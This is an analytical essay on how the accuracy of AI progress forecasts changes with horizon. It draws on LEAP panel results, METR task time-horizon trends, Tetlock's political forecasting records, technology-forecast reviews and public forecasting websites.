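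AI solved one of the problems about a year later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof on 8 September that solutions to the equations can break down in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, at a cost of several million dollars. Another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents built on years of work by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI is in a dispute over credit with another team that had used AI on related problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician on that other team, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with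 Anthropic's AI, Claude, and it too had passed a formal check.

Some panelists had pointed to the right evidence. Panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, which the press later identified as Navier–Stokes, within a year or a year and a half. His date was nearly right, though he named the wrong company. One expert with a low forecast quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who in June 2025 thought the world was "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about such problems. Sceptical panelists also noted that AI was solving less than a tenth of the hardest FrontierMath problems and doubted that it could produce deep new concepts.

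Even so, the panel's question may resolve as "No" for 2027. Murphy and colleagues' rule for a "Yes" requires credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. The institute awards a prize only when at least two years have passed since publication in a suitable outlet and mathematicians generally accept the solution.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because, under the prize rules, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040.

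But LEAP's wording requires a report that someone has found a solution, not a prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, comes close to that for the Riemann hypothesis. It describes the announcement of a formally verified proof as having "enormous historic significance". It also says that reaching a human understanding of the proof will be arduous, defends the institute's "unhurried" evaluation of solutions, and still refers to the Navier–Stokes result as "claims". The Forecasting Research Institute will have to decide whether this meets LEAP's wording.

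The decision matters a great deal for the scores:

| Forecast | Brier score if "Yes" | Brier score if "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 10% by 2027 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, 2% by 2027 | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Experts, 20% by 2030 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, 40% by 2030 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If the prize rules apply, even 2030 is uncertain. Both solutions could meet the two-year condition by then, but the only earlier award, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after publication. A similar wait would last until 2033 or later.

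It is partly fair to read the panel's low numbers for 2027 as forecasts about a committee rather than about AI, since many panelists with low forecasts cited the two-year rule. The low numbers for 2040 are harder to excuse. The rule hardly matters by then, yet a quarter of the experts gave AI a chance of 30% or less of doing within 15 years what it did in one.

Other forecasters were no closer. On Metaculus, in about November 2025, the median forecast for the next solution of a Millennium Prize Problem was September 2031, with a 25% chance of one before October 2028. For the Riemann hypothesis, the median forecast of 21 Metaculus forecasters was December 2059, which was 33 years too late for a forecast made one year ahead.

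### The panel's forecasts of task time horizons

The eighth wave of LEAP, in April and May 2026, also asked about the 80% task time horizon. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the best result by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, less than three weeks into the survey, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which already exceeded the public's median.

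Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. Kokotajlo was using a four-month doubling time that April, which would have given 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

His figure looks closer to the truth. By November the best public models could do tasks that take a person about a working week. If that refers to the usual 50% success rate, and if the 50% time horizon is still about 5.5 times the 80% one, as it was for GPT-5, the 80% time horizon is now about seven hours. This estimate is rough because the ratio may have changed, but it would have to be twice the true value for the experts' median to be right.

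The panel also gave dates for an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Together with the experts' figure for the end of 2026, their date implies that the doubling time would lengthen from seven months to more than three years:

log₂(8 / 3.4) ≈ 1.2 doublings in the 48 months to the end of 2030

The superforecasters' answers imply about 20 months. Few panelists are likely to have expected such a sudden slowdown. More likely, they gave a number for one question and a date for the other without checking that the two agreed. AI researchers similarly gave different dates for HLMI when Grace and colleagues changed the format of the question. Some panelists may also have expected METR to run out of tasks long enough for its measurements. The near forecast was probably too low by about one doubling, and the far one may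 be several years too late.

### Why the two records are hard to compare

Respondents to the AI Digest's survey mostly expected rapid progress, and progress was rapid. The tournament's superforecasters expected much less from AI in 2022. The survey's respondents might have done better than the superforecasters at the same range if they had entered the tournament, so some of the gap between the two records reflects who took part. The LEAP panel, which is closer to the tournament's mix of people, made poor one-year forecasts about mathematics.

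The questions also differed. A forecaster with last month's FrontierMath score can extend a trend, but no score tracks yearly progress towards an Olympiad gold medal or a proof of a famous conjecture. The survey's results fit this, since respondents did best on benchmarks and worse on OpenAI's risk ratings.

The two records also differ in that most of the survey's results compare a median forecast with an outcome, while the tournament's results are probabilities. The survey's median forecast on FrontierMath was 40%, very close to the result of 40.7%, but a median doesn't show how well the forecasters judged their own uncertainty. A forecaster whose 25th and 75th percentiles were 39% and 41% could give the same median as one whose percentiles were 15% and 70%.

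Benchmarks have ceilings, which limit how wrong a forecast can be. The SWE-bench score was 71.7% after o3, and flawed questions may cap scores at 90% to 95%, so anyone who expected progress could not have missed by much more than 20 points. The same error looks larger when measured by failures. Respondents expected AI to fail on 12% of the tasks, and it failed on 19%, over 50% more. Revenue has no such ceiling, which is one reason the error in forecasting it looks so much worse.

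Outcomes are also correlated, since one advance in language models can raise scores on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad in the same year. As with experts who share their errors, four outcomes with a correlation of 0.7 count as only about 1.3 independent ones. In the extreme case where one surprise decided all four of the tournament's AI results, the average probabilities suggest that the superforecasters considered it a one-in-ten event and the domain experts a one-in-four event. A single one-in-four surprise is no evidence of bad forecasting. A better reason to suspect a real bias towards caution is that later groups, asked at other times about other things, mostly erred in the same direction.

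Even that suspicion is based on a single period. The tournament's results and the AI Digest's both end in 2025, and AI advanced quickly throughout. If progress had stalled, the cautious three-year forecasts from 2022 would have looked accurate, while the one-year forecasts from the AI Digest's respondents would have looked badly wrong.

### One group, one question, several ranges

A cleaner test would keep the people and the question the same and change only how far ahead they forecast. Suppose a panel forecasts some quantity for the end of 2030 three times, in December of 2027, 2028 and 2029. Each forecast is scored against the same outcome, so a better score in the last round cannot come from an easier question.

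LEAP asked people on a single day about the Millennium Prize Problems for 2027, 2030 and 2040. This is a weaker test of how accuracy changes with the forecast horizon. The same people answer for each date, but the event is more likely by each later date, and Brier scores depend on how likely events are. The method does reveal inconsistent answers. Murphy and colleagues also plan to repeat some LEAP questions once a year, which would allow a stronger test.

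For quantities, LEAP scores each percentile that a panelist gives. If x is the forecast for quantile q and y is the outcome, the penalty is

q × (y − x) if y is above x, and (1 − q) × (x − y) if y is below x

Suppose a forecaster gives five hours as the 75th percentile for a time horizon. The penalty is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 if the outcome is seven hours, and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 if it is three hours. The first penalty is three times as large because the forecaster gave only a 25% chance to an outcome above five hours. Unlike medians alone, this kind of score can distinguish forecasters who were wrong but unsure from those who were wrong and confident.

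Two adjustments would make the comparison fairer. The first is to measure errors in doublings, rather than hours or dollars, for anything that grows exponentially, since otherwise the errors grow with the quantity itself. The second is to score a simple trend rule on the same questions. If the panel's penalties are 30% lower than the rule's at one year but no lower at three, the panel's judgment adds nothing by the third year. If the panel keeps its 30% lead while everyone's penalties rise, outcomes are harder to predict at three years, but the panel's judgment still helps.

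The test would also need starting points in several years, so that one surprise like ChatGPT could not determine the result, and the same forecasters throughout. That takes time; the tournament's next batch of questions comes due in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

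## Do forecasts in other fields also get worse with distance?

Forecasts in other fields mostly get worse with distance too, but how quickly depends on the subject, and on one public forecasting website the more distant forecasts have scored better. Politics and technology have longer forecasting records than AI. In one of these records, the same people forecast the same events at several distances, a comparison that few AI forecasts with known outcomes allow.

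### Political forecasts at one to five years

In the late twentieth century, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists to estimate the probabilities of political and economic outcomes, both inside and outside their own fields. Most questions in this project, Expert Political Judgment, could be answered within one, three or five years. One typical question was whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years.

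Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy declined toward chance five years out, and people often cite this as proof that longer forecasts are hopeless. Muehlhauser (2019) went back to the scores for *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. The table converts the scores into percentages, using Tetlock's guide to what they mean.

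| Forecasters and range | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

The experts' forecasts got worse with distance, but they had not been far above chance at the start. By the third to fifth year, the experts had lost their small lead over people from other fields, whose calibration improved slightly.

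### Borders and nuclear weapons over 25 years

A few of Tetlock's questions covered much longer periods. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last deadline passed in 2022.

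They compared the forecasters with a simple rule that gives every case the same probability, namely the share of cases in which a change really happened. The rule has an unfair advantage, because nobody could have known that share beforehand. These are the Brier scores:

| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: simple rule | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: simple rule |
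|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Everyone's scores got worse with distance, and the error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders (0.005 a year) as for nuclear weapons (0.002 a year). But the simple rule also got worse, because its error is p × (1 − p) when a share p of the cases change, and that rises as p approaches one half. Borders had changed in 10% of the cases after five years and in 9 of 40 after 25, so the rule's error rose by 0.08, compared with 0.09 for the forecasters. So most of the forecasters' apparent decline on borders came from there being more changes to predict.

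The pattern is less regular when measured against the rule. The nuclear experts only matched the rule at five years, but their error was a third of the rule's at ten years and half at 25. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the rule's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25.

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. For the countries that did acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years, the experts had given an average probability of 72% and the others 52%. When the experts put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Tetlock and his co-authors suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political science has no comparable account of why borders move. An expert could forecast the spread of nuclear weapons fairly well by asking whether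 a state had a weapons programme, whether it felt its existence was threatened, and whether other countries could reassure or pressure it into stopping.

Tetlock and colleagues admit that the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. All the nuclear successes come from three events: the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and North Korea's first test in 2006. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

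The comparison also depends on whether rare events happened to occur, because the group that thought an event less likely scores better until it happens. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. None were used, so the experts scored better. If they had been used before 2007, the experts' average score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

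### Technology forecasts

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked published forecasts of when particular technologies would arrive. Of the nine features they tested, only a forecast's time range and method made a statistically significant difference to its accuracy. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, summarise the success rates as 38% to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones.

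Success is defined loosely here, as the event coming within 30% of the forecast range on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2010 had a range of 20 years, so it succeeded if the event came between 2004 and 2016. A three-year forecast had to be right to within 11 months. The longest forecasts had the most room for error and still did worst, which makes the drop to 14% more convincing. The success rate was steady for forecasts of up to ten years, but the allowed error grew with the range, so the typical error in years must have grown too.

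A good forecast can also fail under the rule. A follow-up that Muehlhauser commissioned from the same research team included a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the forecast failed because employment had already reached 55% in 1985, before the permitted window. Fye and colleagues concluded that long-range forecasts did worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random forecasts they used for comparison.

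Fye's team found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation were best at predicting when. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. By contrast, most AI forecasts of recent years underestimated progress.

Other reviews of technology forecasts found much higher accuracy using a different test. Kott and Perconti asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and judged the statements quite accurate. They counted a technology as real if, by 2020, anyone in the world had a qualified prototype, had put it on sale or was using it experimentally, so a technology that arrived fifteen years early also counted.

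The subject of a forecast can matter more than its distance. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they called very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reviewed the list, and a panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. In computing and communication, about 80% were correct, even 33 years ahead.

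### Two public forecasting websites

PredictionBook is a website where hobbyists record probabilities on anything they like. Charles Dillon's and Niplav's are the two main attempts to use such public records to measure the effect of distance. One set of 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts gives these averages:

| Forecast range | Average Brier score | Score if the stated probabilities had been right | Gap |
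|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1–3 years | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3–5 years | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

On PredictionBook, the forecasts more than five years ahead have the best scores. On Metaculus, where the public data show only the group's combined forecast, longer-range forecasts do worse, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.151 under a year ahead and about 0.17 beyond that. Across individual data points, the correlation between range and Brier score is tiny on both sites, about +0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook.

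The answer also depends on the method. An early analysis of the Metaculus data grouped the forecasts by range before calculating the correlation between range and accuracy, which made distant forecasts look more accurate than near ones. Without the grouping, they looked slightly less accurate.

Estimates of how far ahead forecasts become no better than saying 50% are even less stable. One plausible curve puts that point at 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook. Another curve, which fits almost as well, puts it at 75 days for Metaculus and less than one day for PredictionBook. These estimates vary too much for any of them to be quoted as the limit of foresight.

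### How distant questions can look easier

The most likely explanation for the PredictionBook result is that people ask different kinds of questions about the distant future. Questions about the next month tend to be about uncertain events, such as a close election. Questions about ten years from now include many dramatic events that probably won't happen, and anyone can score well by calling them unlikely.

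A made-up example shows how this can hide a real decline in accuracy. Suppose forecasts on hard questions score 0.20 at short range and 0.24 at long range, while those on easy questions score 0.01 and 0.03. Forecasts on both kinds get worse with distance. If 80% of the short-range questions are hard, the average score is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.162. If only half of the long-range questions are hard, the average is 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.135, which looks better.

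The third column of the PredictionBook table supports this explanation. The score in that column is lower when people give more extreme probabilities. It fell by 0.020 from the shortest range to the longest, while the actual score fell by 0.022. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from people giving more extreme probabilities, as they would on questions with obvious answers.

Comparing early and late forecasts on the same question removes this problem. On both websites, this comparison shows forecasts becoming more accurate as the date approaches. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, found the same on a larger scale. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts and found that accuracy and confidence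 rose together as information came in. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance at that distance, and about as well as they did at 125 days.

But this comparison also has a flaw, which a commenter pointed out in *How feasible is long range forecasting*, an online discussion of Muehlhauser's review. Many questions are about whether something will happen by a certain date, and these get easier just because part of the period has passed. If an earthquake has a 30% chance of striking within a year, a forecaster who knows this expects a Brier score of 0.21 at the start. With one month left and no earthquake so far, the chance has fallen to about 3% and the expected score to 0.03, even though the forecaster is no better at predicting earthquakes.

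TedSanders, a former prediction-market trader, went further in the same discussion, arguing that the slope of any accuracy curve mostly reflects which questions someone chose to ask. The sun will almost certainly exist in ten years, for example, while nobody can predict a coin toss ten years away. This is right about any single average for "the future", but some comparisons are still useful because people can learn how predictable a particular kind of question is.

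### What carries over to AI forecasts two or three years ahead

AI forecasts can be expected to get less accurate with distance too, since this happens in nearly every record that keeps the questions the same, but they can't be assumed to worsen at the same rate. At the rates measured for nuclear weapons and borders, moving a forecast from one year to three would add only 0.004 or 0.01 to its Brier score. The researchers picked those subjects because they change slowly, whereas some AI abilities double within months. The shortest range they measured was also five years. Expert Political Judgment gives scores at one to five years, which is closer to the range needed here, but those forecasts also concern politics and economics.

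In Fye's study, about six in ten technology forecasts of up to ten years missed by more than 30% of their range or never came true. As a rough guide, then, an error of a year would be ordinary for an AI milestone forecast three years ahead. The drop to 14% has no bearing on such a forecast, because it concerns ranges beyond ten years. The study also doesn't compare one-year forecasts with three-year ones, because its shortest band covers one to five years.

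Expertise probably helps with some AI questions more than others. Questions about what AI systems will be able to do resemble the nuclear questions, because specialists know which technical steps remain. Domain experts also beat superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament. Questions about regulation or public reaction look more like the border questions, where specialists had no advantage. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were for one to six months ahead, so they are weak evidence of superforecasters' skill at three years.

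Lowering the probabilities of distant events, as the websites' results suggest, would make AI forecasts worse. On PredictionBook, events more than a year away happened less often than people expected, and a correction fitted to forecasts one to three years ahead turns a stated 40% into 26%. Domain experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The same correction would have cut that to zero, though AI reached gold-medal level in 2025.

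A simple check on consistency does carry over. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening within T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

so 10% for one year becomes 27% for three. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years then raised their figures too little for 10 and 25. Someone who gives an AI event a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and 15% by the end of 2029 is implying that the yearly chance will drop to under 3% after the first year. There may be a reason for that, such as an expected slowdown, but the forecaster should be able to name it.

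## Why does a forecast get harder after the first year?

AI progress is easier to forecast one year ahead because most of what will shape it is already visible, even though the best models change several times within the year. Companies have ordered the chips, builders are putting up the data centres, and the next models are already in training. The last two years of a three-year forecast are harder because they depend on chips that nobody has ordered and methods that nobody has tried.

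Some evidence supports the comparison. Sarma and colleagues find that trends in computing power and investment help predict the near future, because hardware economics drives computing power and investors risk their own money. Training also takes months, so companies will train many of the models people use in December 2027 on hardware they have already bought or reserved.

Employees of AI companies can best see how AI is progressing, because they can test models that the public cannot. An outsider who forecasts next year's public models is partly guessing at what insiders already know.

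### Small differences in growth compound

The task time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the measured pace depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision from January, gives three doubling times:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
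| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Later models hardly changed the first two figures. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* puts them at about 188 and 129 days for models released up to April 2026.

METR rounds the first figure to seven months, and the second is a little over four. If d is the doubling time, growth over a time t is 2^(t/d), so the two rates give:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
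|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 10.8 times | 35 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 512 times |
| Gap between them | 2.4 times | 5.9 times | 14.5 times |

Tasks in November 2026 take a person one working week. After a year of growth, they would take about three weeks at the slower rate or eight weeks at the faster one, and a planner could probably work with either figure. After three years, they would take 35 weeks, most of a year's work for one person, or 512 weeks, about a decade's work.

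The gap between forecasts grows even when they use the same years of data. METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. Forecasts from the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of 2.2 after one year and nearly 11 after three.

A simple model separates two sources of error. Measure growth in doublings, and suppose the forecaster is unsure of the yearly growth rate, with a standard deviation of s. Suppose each year also brings some good or bad luck, with a standard deviation of v and no connection to the luck of other years. A mistake about the rate repeats every year, so after t years it is t times as large. Luck partly cancels out, so only its variance (the square of the standard deviation) adds up from year to year. Together they give

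variance of the error = s²t² + v²t

If s and v are both half a doubling, the variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 at one year and 2.25 + 0.75 = 3 at three years. The typical error is the square root of the variance, which is 0.71 doublings at one year and 1.73 at three. The forecast is therefore typically off by a factor of 1.6 at one year and 3.3 at three.

Half of the one-year variance is luck, which further study can't reduce. At three years, three quarters of the variance comes from the growth rate, so measuring the rate better would improve longer forecasts more than one-year forecasts. Half a doubling may also be too low a value for s, because METR's three doubling times correspond to 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year, which differ from each other by more than half a doubling.

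The formula assumes that the true growth rate never changes. If the rate shifts at the end of each year by an independent amount with a standard deviation of w, the variance gains a third term:

w² × (t − 1)t(2t − 1) / 6

This term is zero at one year and 5w² at three. If w is also half a doubling, the typical three-year error rises to 2.06 doublings, while the one-year error stays at 0.71. Most of the other factors that make longer AI forecasts harder also change the pace of progress, but usually too late to affect a one-year forecast.

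### Chips, money and power

The computing power used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010, according to *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026). At that pace, training would use more than four times as much computing power in one year and more than 64 times as much in three. Companies may already have arranged the fourfold increase, but the 64-fold increase needs chip factories, power supplies and loans, many of which nobody has approved yet.

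Funding may be the least certain of these. Pohl, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, collected answers from the campus's AI experts on what they would be watching in 2026, and Stuart Russell's was whether the AI bubble would burst. A crash would quickly stop new orders, but many of the data centres under construction would still open, so the main effect on what AI can do would probably come in the second and third years.

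Growth could also slow without a crash. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out what would follow in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, the task time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come only from experiments, which also need compute, and after a while they improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. Both routes to a longer time horizon then depend on chips. If the two kinds of compute grow together, the result is

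growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant, which they estimate from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

One forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute up to 2030, as reported by The Information. Under that projection, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies.

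Simpler numbers show why the delay differs so much between milestones. Suppose the doubling time is seven months for the next two years and 14 months after that:

| Doublings needed | Wait at a constant pace | Wait with the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 months | 21 months | None |
| 5 | 35 months | 46 months | 11 months |
| 8 | 56 months | 88 months | 32 months |

A milestone three doublings away comes before the slowdown, so it isn't delayed. The 80% time horizon is shorter than the 50% one, so it needs more doublings to reach a month, and more of them happen during the slowdown.

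The evidence for a constant c is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family used the same algorithms but differed in size. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in time horizons. But the largest models gained somewhat less than the slope implied. If returns to compute diminish this way, the delay to one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

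Part of the forecast has already proved too slow. On the old trend, models should reach one-week tasks two doublings, or 14 months, before one-month tasks, which puts one-week tasks no earlier than late 2027. Public models reached them by November 2026. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with a model in which compute determines everything. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed software alone could not produce runaway progress. When they added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They did not include AI researchers, whose number could grow much faster.

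Their dates are therefore doubtful, but the timing of the effect is less doubtful. Even if c is only roughly right, a slowdown that begins in 2028 barely affects a forecast for the end of 2027.

### New methods and faster research

Progress depends on ideas as well as chips. AI models have improved predictably as companies gave them more parameters, data and compute. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws, but Hobbs and colleagues describe them as "consistent trends observed from past data, not immutable rules". The trends could weaken, or a new method could supersede them, much as Szilard's idea superseded the method Rutherford knew.

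New methods take time to reach finished models, so they are less likely to upset a short forecast. Suppose a major new method has a 20% chance of appearing in any given year and then takes six months to reach public models. To affect those models within one year, it must appear in the first six months, and the chance of that is 11%. The chance that it affects them within three years is 43%.

Nobody knows precisely how fast methods have improved, even in the past. Whitfill and colleagues' best estimate is that each year's better algorithms had the same effect as using 3.5 times as much training compute, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 times to 37 times.

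A new method can also produce a burst of progress that looks like a lasting trend. When companies began training models to reason step by step, this training used a small share of their chips, so they could expand it much faster than their total computing power. Hobbs and colleagues thought the growth of this training would probably slow by 2026, as it approached the total available. Extending the fast years in a straight line therefore risked a small error one year ahead and a large one three years ahead. Progress actually sped up in 2026, so either the slowdown came late or something else made up for it.

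AI's contribution to AI research may be part of the explanation, and it makes long forecasts much harder. In August, Lifland and colleagues noted that people disagree strongly about whether the task time horizon will grow faster than exponentially, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions. The scenarios in the next table all begin with a four-month doubling and differ only in how long each later doubling takes compared with the one before.

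| Each doubling takes | Growth after one year | Growth after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 6.7 times | 106 times |
| The same time | 8 times | 512 times |
| 10% less time | 10.4 times | 3.8 million times |

After one year, the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of less than 1.6, which is too small to detect with measurements as noisy as METR's. After three years, they differ by a factor of more than 35,000. The largest figure has no practical meaning, since multiplying a one-week task by it gives a task of about 70,000 years. But all three cases would look similar at the end of 2027, so a forecaster could be right about that year without knowing which case was true.

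### Benchmarks run out

A forecast also needs a way to measure the outcome. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release: the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Next year's score on a new benchmark will usually be informative, but the score in three years may be close to 100%, and a forecaster learns little from having guessed that correctly.

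Replacing the tasks solves one problem but also changes the measured trend. In its January revision, METR increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed. Extending the two trends gives time horizons that differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 3.3 after three.

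ErnestScribbler's robustness check covered errors in the times people took to complete tasks, but not the choice of tasks. It also could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a difference that could bias the doubling time.

Even the present level of AI capability is hard to measure once few test tasks are too hard for the best models. In February 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR's David Rein warned on Twitter that the measurement was extremely noisy, and the newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical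 artifact. The ends of the interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. The uncertainty about AI's level that month was therefore larger than the growth a forecaster might expect over the following year.

Task length may stop being a useful measure of AI ability within three years, so a forecast of "one-year tasks by 2029" may have no agreed meaning in 2029. Cotra doubts that many tasks are inherently a year long. A programmer fixing a small bug has to keep the whole problem in mind, but a project of several months usually breaks down into pieces that different people can do. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide large projects among themselves, they might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it.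 One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change and was not surprised that models did worse on the open-ended tasks. The new tasks let forecasters measure further progress, but forecasters also have to allow for another change in what METR's results measure.

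Benchmark scores can also become a worse guide to useful work over time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style extrapolations with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam reconstructed the extrapolated horizons from general benchmark scores, so the comparison is not between two direct measurements of the same thing. A constant gap would also matter less than its size suggests, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate. It matters more that the gap is widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, even a correct three-year forecast of the benchmark would be a poor forecast of useful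 work.

### Forecasts that alter their own outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can change what it predicts by influencing companies and governments. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote that they intended *AI 2027* to predict accurately, not to recommend a course of action, but they also hoped it would start a broad conversation about how to steer toward good futures. If readers act on the scenario, it becomes less accurate.

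The same problem is more acute in the group's newer forecast, which gives a date of 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), assuming no deliberate slowdown. In the same article, Lifland and colleagues call a pause or a substantial slowdown incredibly urgent. If they succeed in bringing one about, the forecast's assumption will no longer hold. Mowshowitz also says joint action by companies or governments would make his dates later.

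A forecaster who wants an unconditional probability has to include the effect of publishing it. Suppose an SAR has an 80% chance of arriving by some date if nobody reacts, and publishing a probability p creates a chance of p/2 that governments or companies prevent it. If the forecaster publishes 80%, the chance of prevention is 40% and the true probability falls to 48%. The only figure that remains correct after publication solves

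p = 0.8 × (1 − p/2)

which gives p ≈ 57%. In practice nobody knows how strongly people will react, so the forecaster cannot do this calculation with much confidence.

A forecast of rapid progress could also bring the date forward if it persuades investors to pay for more chips or one country to race another. Sarma and colleagues list this "reflexivity" among the limitations of current forecasting methods.

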